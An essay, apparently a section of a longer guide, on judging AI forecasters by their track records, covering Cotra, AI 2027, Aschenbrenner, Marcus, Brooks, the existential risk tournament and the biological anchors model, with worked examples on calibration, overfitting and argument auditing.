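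Cotra scored them in a mid-August post on Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had clearly done two of the 80% tasks: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple two-hour game from a one-paragraph request, and it seemed close to making a coherent four-minute film. Whether it could organise a child's birthday party was unclear, and the two AI models Cotra used to help with the scoring gave different answers.

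AI had not done four of the five 20% tasks, and it was far from being able to organise a wedding for a hundred guests. The fifth task was to write a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper. Cotra counted this prediction as "beaten in spirit".

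That makes three probable successes in the first set and one arguable success in the second, with four and a half months left, which is close to what the stated odds imply. Cotra nevertheless concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. The timing does point that way, but scoring in August favours this conclusion, because a prediction for December can already have come true but can't yet have failed. Cotra's numerical forecast is stronger evidence of faster progress. It predicted the length of software tasks that the best model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Cotra's median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which already looked too low by early March.

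### Scoring a scenario by its pace

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI automates coding and then AI research, reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier written a similar forecast of the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes that forecast as a rough but mostly fair account of what then happened, though one of Kokotajlo's co-authors wrote that assessment.

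The scenario made many numerical predictions, so its authors could estimate how fast events were moving compared with it. If events take ten months to get as far as the scenario gets in six and a half, their pace is 65%. The scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, which is a pace of about a third. On SWE-Bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

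AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) combined fifteen such comparisons and put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what was predicted. The figure depends on the averaging method, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. AI Futures Project averaged within each category first, so that computing power counted once, and got 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

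A simplified example shows why the gap is so large. Suppose progress matches the predicted pace for seven predictions about computing, and is half as fast as predicted for eight others, spread across four other categories. The average over all 15 predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or 73% of the predicted pace. The average over the five categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%.

The choice also affects what the grade implies about the future. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives about 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would arrive after 51 months, in mid-2029, and at 84% after 39 months, in mid-2028. The authors averaged by category, which gave them the lower grade of 65%. Their reason was sensible, since computing power is a weaker indicator than other measures of what AI can do.

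Self-grading was more problematic for the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in the originally published graph, but that graph contained an error. Against a corrected curve from the same model, the pace was 104%. The grading includes both figures. A strict outside scorer would use the published graph, because readers saw that one in April 2025.

A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% relied too much on benchmarks and data centres. By the authors' own estimates, AI had sped up AI research by only 17% of what they had predicted. The objection is fair, because the whole scenario depends on that speed-up. But part of the shortfall arose because the authors had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario, so they had partly misjudged conditions at that time. One author replied that companies' revenue had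 since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% as a working figure. The increase doesn't simply reflect faster progress since February, because the update also dropped older predictions from the count, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 that had gone badly. The largest remaining error was about public attention to AI, and one author later suggested dropping that prediction too because it has little to do with how fast AI improves. That may well be right, but scorers who choose which predictions to count after seeing the results can move the total in whichever direction they like.

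Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024, made similarly bold predictions. Two years later, a public scorecard graded eight of them. Three were on track, including the growth of investment and of computing power, and one was wrong. Two were still open, including the central claim that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and two were too early to judge.

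The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting lead. By mid-2026 the best Chinese downloadable models were three to six months behind the leading proprietary ones. One reader objected that the best models were still proprietary, and the scorecard's maker conceded that the miss was not huge. The maker had at least stated that a gap of more than about eighteen months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict.

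The maker also declined to give Aschenbrenner credit on revenue. His essay had sketched revenue of about $100 billion a year, while spring figures were over $25 billion for OpenAI and about $20 billion for Anthropic. But Todd puts their combined revenue at $100 billion by July, so the judgement may have become outdated almost immediately if the essay's figure was for the whole industry rather than a single company.

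### When revising a forecast shows learning

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. When the group published its scenario in April 2025, its members thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. They then moved their forecasts even later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that Kokotajlo gave a date of "around 2030" after an update that December, because things were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

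In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. These are the median dates that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland gave for an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

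The largest revision came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The group changed its forecasts mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

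Critics often treat such changes as a sign that forecasters don't know what they are doing, but someone who never revised would be ignoring evidence. There is a rough way to tell learning from instability. Sensible revisions can't be predicted in advance, because anything foreseeable should already be in the estimate. They also shouldn't be too large overall. For a yes-or-no question with an initial probability p, the squares of all the changes up to the final answer should, on average, add up to

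p(1 − p)

When a good forecaster starts at probability p, the squared changes in the forecast, including the final move to 0 or 1, should add up to p(1 − p) on average. This is the average squared distance between p and the outcome, and the squared changes add up to it because good revisions average zero whatever came before. For a forecast that starts at 30%, the total should average 0.21. Going up to 60%, back to 30% and up to 60% again gives 3 × 0.3² = 0.27 before the question is settled. This can happen once by bad luck, but a forecaster who does it on question after question is reacting to noise.

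The published medians moved earlier three times in a row during 2026. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction is probably reacting too little each time, though three in a row is weak evidence because it happens a quarter of the time by chance. A proper test would need the probability of one fixed event at every date, which the medians don't give. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi also complains of underreaction, saying that people should have made a large part of the November revision months earlier, when the companies were already describing the acceleration.

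The forecasters deserve credit for saying in February which evidence they would watch, including revenue, the length of coding tasks and AI's effect on the speed of research. Their later revisions used all of these. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo revised his estimate of how quickly the length of task AI can handle doubles, from every 5.5 months to every 4. But he also cut the task length required for full automation of coding from three years to one because a new model impressed him, which is harder for others to check. In August the forecasters clarified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Some of them hadn't always assumed this, so their timelines may have shortened partly because the question changed.

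The November revision depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, and in August even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to so large an effect by then. They reasonably doubted the model after this surprise but found no clear explanation of what had gone wrong. But METR's range for the whole speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, with 80% of the extra pace due to AI, AI's share would multiply progress by only 1.24. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public report. Whether the revision was justified or an overreaction depends largely on where the true speed-up falls in METR's range.

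### The sceptics' scores

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's AI, published 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by confidence. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counts 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. If "high confidence" meant 90%, those predictions were well calibrated, with an average Brier score of about 0.06.

However, the predictions were easy to get right. Marcus's *Review of past predictions* gives the original wording, and at least nine of the high-confidence predictions say that something will continue, such as copyright lawsuits, light regulation in the United States or mistakes in reasoning. Anyone guessing no change would have got most of these right. Some could hardly have failed, because a single embarrassing mistake by a chatbot would show that mistakes continued. A critic who examined Marcus's predictions for 2024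 at Marcus's request suggested reversing each one and asking which version fits better, but for a vague prediction the answer depends on who is judging.

Predicting no change still takes some judgement when other people predict a revolution. Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, and Marcus was right to reject this. Marcus also made a checkable prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks on a list he had agreed on with the researcher Miles Brundage, and he counts it as correct.

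The headline count omits Marcus's less confident predictions. One was that the valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose that year from $300 billion to $500 billion. Marcus made a similar error the year before and has admitted he was "flat out wrong about investors". Todd adds a more serious miss. In July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". But Marcus also predicted that AI would become an election issue in 2026, and the State of AI Report confirms that opposition to data centres became a campaign issue and that critics of the centres won primaries.

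Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, has the longest track record of the forecasters covered here. On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that the predictions have held up pretty well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

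Many of Brooks's predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction can be wrong only by being too pessimistic. Suppose an invention had only a 2% chance of arriving each year from 2018. "No earlier than 2028" would then come true about 82% of the time (0.98^10), even if the forecaster had no idea when to expect it. Brooks also gave some latest dates, which can be wrong by being too optimistic, and one has failed. He predicted regular tourist flights to the edge of space, more than one a week, by 2026, and they won't happen this year.

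Brooks's predictions about the physical world still look good compared with what companies were promising in 2018. Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not reach fifty large American cities before 2028. Brooks (2026) reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo, the leading service, was operating in five such cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks also predicted that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. So far nobody has reliably demonstrated a robot that can help with even one of these tasks.

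Brooks grades more generously elsewhere. The category "hemming and hawing" covers things that seem to have arrived early but, in Brooks's view, aren't what people were promised. This is sometimes reasonable, since driverless taxis do rely on remote staff, and Brooks agreed to count them anyway for the fifty-city prediction. Brooks is more lenient with a 2018 prediction that the AI field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027. Brooks counts large language models as fulfilling it, while admitting to having had no idea what the big thing would be. Large language models are a form of deep learning, so a strict scorer would leave that prediction open.

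### What the scores can't settle

The enthusiasts' accurate forecasts were mostly about benchmarks and revenue, and the sceptics' were mostly about robots, reliability and other things that changed slowly. These records don't conflict much. Together they suggest that AI improved very quickly at tasks with checkable answers and earned more money than almost anyone expected, while the public took less notice than the enthusiasts predicted and household robots barely advanced. Forecasters did best when they had a series of past figures and were predicting only a year ahead. Over longer periods, even forecasters with good records were often off by a factor of two.

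Hardly any of the scored questions are about whether institutions can adapt to AI, whether high scores on research benchmarks lead to automated research, or whether powerful systems will stay under human control. OpenAI's risk ratings come closest to the question of control, but they measure how dangerous OpenAI thinks its own models are. Apart from Brooks's, almost none of the settled forecasts extended more than two years ahead.

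One of the larger disagreements does have a date. AI Futures gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028, and Marcus has predicted that there will be no artificial general intelligence in 2026 or 2027. Suppose the two sides agreed on a definition, and their probabilities were 50% and 5%. The arrival of such an AI in time would favour AI Futures by ten to one, but its absence would favour Marcus by only about two to one (95% against 50%), so AI Futures could be wrong without losing much credibility. Its forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so it can't be scored if companies or governments do, as AI Futures is urging them to.

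## Whether a good record carries over to new and distant questions

Someone who forecast AI benchmark scores well in 2025 may be no better than anyone else at forecasting employment in 2040. A good record is evidence about a new question only if the skill behind it also works on that question. The skill may not carry over if the subject is different, the date is much further away, or the world has changed since the forecaster earned the record. How much this matters depends on why a record is evidence, and philosophers disagree about that.

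### Why a prediction might count for more than an explanation

Explaining why AI became so good at mathematics is easy now that it has happened. Since the nineteenth century, philosophers have argued about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from fitting one already known, which they call accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who thought a theory couldn't predict something surprising by luck, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes agreed with Mill. He thought that people who propose a theory in advance usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason provides the extra support, whatever the timing.

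The philosopher Patrick Maher gave an example that makes Whewell's side look stronger. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and predicts heads on the next toss. Another writes down all 100 results before the first toss, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. The two lists are identical, but nearly everyone would rather bet with the second person. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2^99, or about 1 in 6 × 10^29. Even if only one person in a trillion could foresee coin tosses, the odds that the second person is one of them would now be about 6 × 10^17 to 1. The first person's list is no evidence of ability, because they would have written down whatever came up.

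So a record can show that someone has a reliable method even when nobody knows what the method is. But Maher's predictor has to call only one more toss of the same coin, and real records are far shorter than the predictor's. Someone guessing at even odds has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making ten correct calls in a row. If a thousand commentators guess at random, there is a 62% chance that at least one will do this, and that commentator will be the one who gets media attention.

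Marc Lange, another philosopher, changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. The person who watched them now seems about as good a guide to the next toss as the person who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern. Likewise, readers who can see why a forecast should be right learn less from the forecaster's record.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Data contain errors and accidents, so a curve that overfits them by passing through every point will usually do worse on new data than a simpler curve that misses a few. They imagine two scientists, Penny, who builds a theory from some of the data and then predicts the rest, and Annie, who sees all the data before building hers. If we know nothing else about the theories, Penny's success is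 a reason to prefer hers, since an overfitted theory would probably have failed.

If we can inspect both theories, we can check for overfitting directly, and after that it no longer matters who predicted what. One method takes the natural logarithm of the probability that a theory's best version gives to the data, and subtracts the number of adjustable parts. A theory with eight adjustable parts beats one with three only if it makes the data more than e^5, or about 150, times as probable.

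Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, call this a qualified defence of prediction and point out that it concerns fitting curves to data, not choosing between broad theories. Forecasts of AI's effects on society often depend on broad theories, but the warning about adjustable parts still applies to them. A commentator who needs a separate cause for every recent jump in AI's abilities has probably fitted the explanation too closely to the past for it to help much in predicting the future.

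Hindsight may have one advantage over prediction, though it isn't a better guide in general. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data are less likely to have been manipulated when a scientist fits a theory to data that already exist. Someone who has publicly predicted a result has a reason to want it to come out that way. This is an obvious concern when a chief executive predicts how much of the company's code AI will write and the company's own staff then count it.

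### From other subjects to AI

The largest test of whether general forecasting skill works on AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats to humanity. The tournament had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone and then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and participants revised their forecasts throughout.

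The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few participants changed their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and the median expert at 6%, and the two groups were furthest apart on AI. The format may partly explain why so few were persuaded. One participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the argument by the time it came.

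By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
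| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts were closer every time. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. They clearly aren't independent, since all four depend on how fast language models improved. Treated as a single test, they favour the experts' view by only about 3 to 1.

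Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters probably caught up on the questions about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, though by less than the experts did. The overall score hides this difference between topics. A general habit of expecting slow change would produce it, because that habit makes forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen.

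Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. On such questions, a reader who has past figures may do as well by extending the trend as by consulting a superforecaster.

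Experts haven't always forecast AI better than generalists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two contests organised by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning. In 2021, professional forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. In the next contest, which covered 2023, they underestimated progress again, and AI experts were even further off. Generalists were too low in all three exercises. It seems reasonable to raise a generalist's next benchmark forecast a little, but these misses don't show how to adjust the same person's estimate of extinction risk.

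### From months to decades

Accuracy on the early questions in the 2022 tournament has so far not shown whose long-run estimates to trust, though the organisers hoped it would. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

This undercuts one argument for the superforecasters' low numbers, that people with better records see less danger. Within the tournament they saw neither less nor more. But the result doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless over long periods, because the study could easily have missed a real relationship. Scores on 38 questions are partly luck. If a share s of the differences between people's scores reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of ρ between skill and views on risk will appear as roughly

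ρ√s

Suppose s is 0.3, since many of the questions moved together, and ρ is also 0.3. The measured correlation would then be about 0.16. With 169 people, chance often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so a real link of that size would go unnoticed nearly half the time.

The early questions were also a poor test of the disagreement. Participants who were most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions, and a result that both sides expected can't favour either. One question due in 2030 should be a better test: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one, though a no would barely favour the superforecasters.

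The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

There is little direct evidence about the accuracy of forecasts over decades. Luke Muehlhauser's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, written for Open Philanthropy, found that we can learn very little from past exercises. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and usually there was no simple guess to compare their forecasts with. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies had gone back to check the forecasts.

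The superforecasters' reputation comes mostly from questions that closed within one to six months. Those results are a little encouraging, since superforecasters were about as good a year before a question closed as four months before. That is compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, but forecasts for 2100 look much further ahead than a year.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is the best long-range study, but it is small. It revisits forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. The 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. Both groups spent about a minute per country.

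Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast better than people from other fields, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes did slightly worse than people from other fields, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. As the forecast period lengthened, errors on borders also grew about two and a half times as fast as errors on proliferation.

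An expert's advantage can therefore last for decades on one subject and be absent on a neighbouring one. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while the causes of secession are much less clear. If they are right, forecasts of computing power should stay accurate for longer than forecasts of how institutions will respond to AI. But only three countries in the study changed their nuclear status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the evidence for the specialists' advantage comes from very few events.

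The same people also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists rightly gave lower figures than the others for the next 10 years (5% against 13%) and 25 years (11% against 18%). For the next 100 years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so knowing who had the better record didn't help with the most distant question.

Readers can at least check whether someone's short- and long-range numbers fit together. If the risk is f in each period and stays constant, the chance of at least one event in T periods is

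1 − (1 − f)^T

A forecaster who gives something a 10% chance of happening within five years should therefore give it about a 41% chance within twenty-five, unless they can say why the risk will fall. Most people in the study who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little.

Wording also matters more at long range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Firms would need time to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a very long time for that. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave estimates of the probability of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. The wording probably affected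 the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested that.

### From ordinary times to a changed economy

A forecaster's long record on exactly the right subject can also stop being useful when people start behaving differently. Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that past statistical patterns are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because the policy changes what people expect and therefore what they do.

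Suppose a shop sells 100 coats in an ordinary week and 300 in the week of its annual surprise sale. The manager decides to hold a sale every fourth week and expects to sell an average of (3 × 100 + 300)/4, or 150 coats a week. But customers learn to wait for the sales. Ordinary weeks fall to 50 coats and sale weeks to 250, so the shop still averages 100 a week, most of them at a discount. The manager's figures were accurate, but they came from customers who didn't know a sale was coming.

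Lucas was writing about government policy, but a new technology can cause the same problem. An employer may have found over many years that people who write careful application letters are careful workers. Once every applicant can have AI write the letter, the employer's excellent record at picking staff from their letters is no longer worth much. Forecasts of jobs and growth depend on many patterns of this kind, including how quickly firms reorganise and what they do with the money they save.

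The critique doesn't show that any particular pattern will break, though people who expect AI to transform the economy sometimes use it as if it did. They need to say whose behaviour will change and why, not just that "this time is different". In the shop example, it is easy to identify the customers and their reason for waiting.

Forecasters who assume that calm will continue can also look better than they are when it does. Tetlock and colleagues calculated how the nuclear forecasts would have scored if a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The proliferation specialists, who had the better actual record, would have scored 0.85 on the war questions, and the others 0.73. The best forecasters in the study also stayed closest to the constant-risk formula, so a sudden change in the underlying risk might have hurt their scores most.

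That isn't a reason to ignore their record. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, giving the best forecasters no extra weight means being certain that, after a break, nothing can be learned from the past. Hardly anyone has grounds for that certainty about AI.

### A checklist for discounting a record

1. Count only past forecasts about the same kind of claim. Fifty good forecasts of benchmark scores are weak evidence about jobs.
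2. Find the longest period over which anyone has scored the forecaster. If it is two years and the new forecast is for 2045, the record suggests good general judgement but doesn't show that the forecaster's 5% means 5%.
3. If the forecaster didn't beat the no-change and trend guesses, use those guesses instead wherever past figures exist.
4. Look at the direction of the misses. Several misses on the same side justify a correction to the next forecast of that type, though not to forecasts on other subjects.
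5. Ask what the forecaster's opponents expected. If they expected the same results, the record gives no reason to prefer one side.
6. Name the behaviour that has to stay the same for the forecaster's experience to apply, and discount heavily if AI is likely to change it.
7. Check whether the forecaster became well known because of one spectacular success. If so, score only the forecasts they have made since.

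## Checking the reasoning behind a forecast

When a forecaster's record covers only short-run questions or other subjects, a reader has to examine the argument. This takes less technical knowledge than people tend to expect, because many of the errors in published AI forecasts are missing premises, arithmetic mistakes, or inputs the forecaster admits are guesses.

### Auditing an argument

1. Write out the premises as separate sentences, with the conclusion last.
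2. Ask whether the conclusion would have to be true if every premise were. If not, find the missing premise and add it.
3. Mark each premise as measured or guessed. A figure that someone measured under different conditions is partly a guess.
4. Change one number at a time and recalculate, to find the number that moves the answer most.
5. Vary that number across the range that informed people would accept.
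6. Write down what observation would show the forecast to be wrong, and by when.

Suppose a commentator argues that by 2030 AI will halve the time a person spends on each translation, so half of all translators will lose their jobs. The conclusion doesn't follow, because customers might order more translations once they are cheaper. Adding the premise that orders stay the same makes the argument valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. But the argument still isn't well supported, because researchers can measure the time saved in trials but can only guess the number of orders in 2030. If orders rise by 30%, then 1.3 × 0.5, or 65%, of the jobs remain, and if orders double, all of them do. The forecast is wrong if the number of translators in 2030 hasn't fallen by close to half.

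The commentator could also describe which agencies will close first and what their staff will do next, but those details wouldn't give anyone more reason to believe the argument. Each added detail could also turn out false, and ten independent details with a 70% chance each have only about a 3% chance of all being right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland agreed with the interviewer that many of the AI 2027 scenario's concrete details were unlikely, as they would be in any concrete story about the future. He said the authors had tried to get the most important points right, such as the timing, and those are the points that need support.

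### Biological anchors

The best-known timeline model of the early 2020s shows how an argument can be mostly right and still give a poor estimate of the date. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when someone could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. She used the human brain and its evolution as rough guides (the "anchors") to how much computation that would take.

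The first step was to estimate how much computation such an AI would do when running. Cotra settled on about 10^16 arithmetic operations per second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. The second was to estimate the cost of training it with the methods of 2020:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and P is the number of adjustable values in the model, which she put at around 3 × 10^14. K and α come from experiments on how much data larger models need. H, the horizon length, is roughly how long the model has to act before it can learn whether it did well. The third step was to project how fast cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms would make training affordable.

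Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought that anything from one second to several years was plausible. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the choice of H can change the answer by a factor of more than ten million. Her medians for this family of estimates ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations. She treated short, medium and long horizons as three separate hypotheses and added three more, based on the computation done over a human lifetime, the computation done over all of evolution, and the information in the genome. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she gave these hypotheses 90% of the weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) summarises the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

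Alexander reviewed the model again in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and found that most of its premises had held up well. AI did improve mainly because companies used more computing power. Cotra's projections of spending and of the price of computation were close to what happened, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But the model's date in the 2050s now looks much too late, and most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 by 2022.

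Alexander mainly blames the figure for algorithmic progress, which is how much less computation it takes each year to reach the same result. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, but the later measurements showed about 200%. Over ten years, training becomes about 14 times as efficient at 30% a year and about 59,000 times as efficient at 200%.

A reader checking the forecast in 2020 could have identified this number as weak, because Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computation needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on broad abilities. Later research found that algorithms improved much faster on hard problems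 at the frontier than on the old image test, which had become easy and left little room for improvement.

Alexander took the newer figures from John Crox's report card, *Takeoff speeds update*, which re-examined the researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. In Davidson's model, effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grew about 2.5-fold a year. The measured rate was about 12-fold in Crox's report card and 10.7-fold in Alexander's table.

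A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Suppose transformative AI needs 10^34, near the middle of Cotra's range. Effective compute then has to grow by a factor of 10^11, and if it grows g times a year, this takes

11 / log₁₀(g) years

At 2.5 times a year, that takes about 28 years, so the date is 2048. At 10.7 times a year, it takes under 11 years, so the date is about 2031.

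The same formula suggests that algorithmic progress was the largest error in the growth rate but not the only big one. If algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3 to Davidson's 2.5, computing power contributed a factor of 1.9. The measured figures are 3.0 for algorithms and 3.6 for computing power. Correcting only the algorithms figure moves the date from 2048 to 2034, while correcting only the computing power figure moves it to 2036. Part of the error in computing power came from training runs getting longer, which both Cotra and Davidson had left out.

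Crox also tested the inputs separately in Davidson's full model, in which AI could originally automate the whole economy around 2040. Using the measured growth rates alone brought this forward to late 2034. Crox then assumed that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation would need far less computation than Davidson had thought, about 2 × 10^32 operations instead of 10^36. That change alone brought the date forward to 2032, and both together gave late 2028. Crox's headline date of roughly 2030 is the average over scenarios running from 2026 to 2035, with 2027 or 2028 as the central one. The 2.5% assumption moved the date more than the growth rates did, and Crox admits that it is hard to ground in data.

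*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that the original model's method was wrong, because estimating the computation needed for human-level AI was the hard part and nobody understood it well enough to guess. Multiplying rough guesses often works for everyday quantities. If five guesses are each off by a factor of about two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. But the method fails when one of the guesses could be off by a factor of a million.

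The critic's favourite example is the evolution anchor, which adds up the computation done by every animal in our evolutionary past. Over 90% of it comes from nematodes, a kind of tiny worm. Alexander replied that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing both barely changes the median. That defends the median reasonably well, but not the probabilities at either end, such as the 10% by 2031. It also doesn't address the critic's main complaint, which was that a process that accepts an estimate based mostly on nematodes may be producing other bad numbers that are harder to spot.

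The premise about how much computation is needed remains untested, because nobody has yet trained an AI that clearly settles it. Alexander thinks the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but this is an impression. The model remains valuable because it separated its premises, so people could correct the growth rate without starting again.

### Carlsmith's six premises

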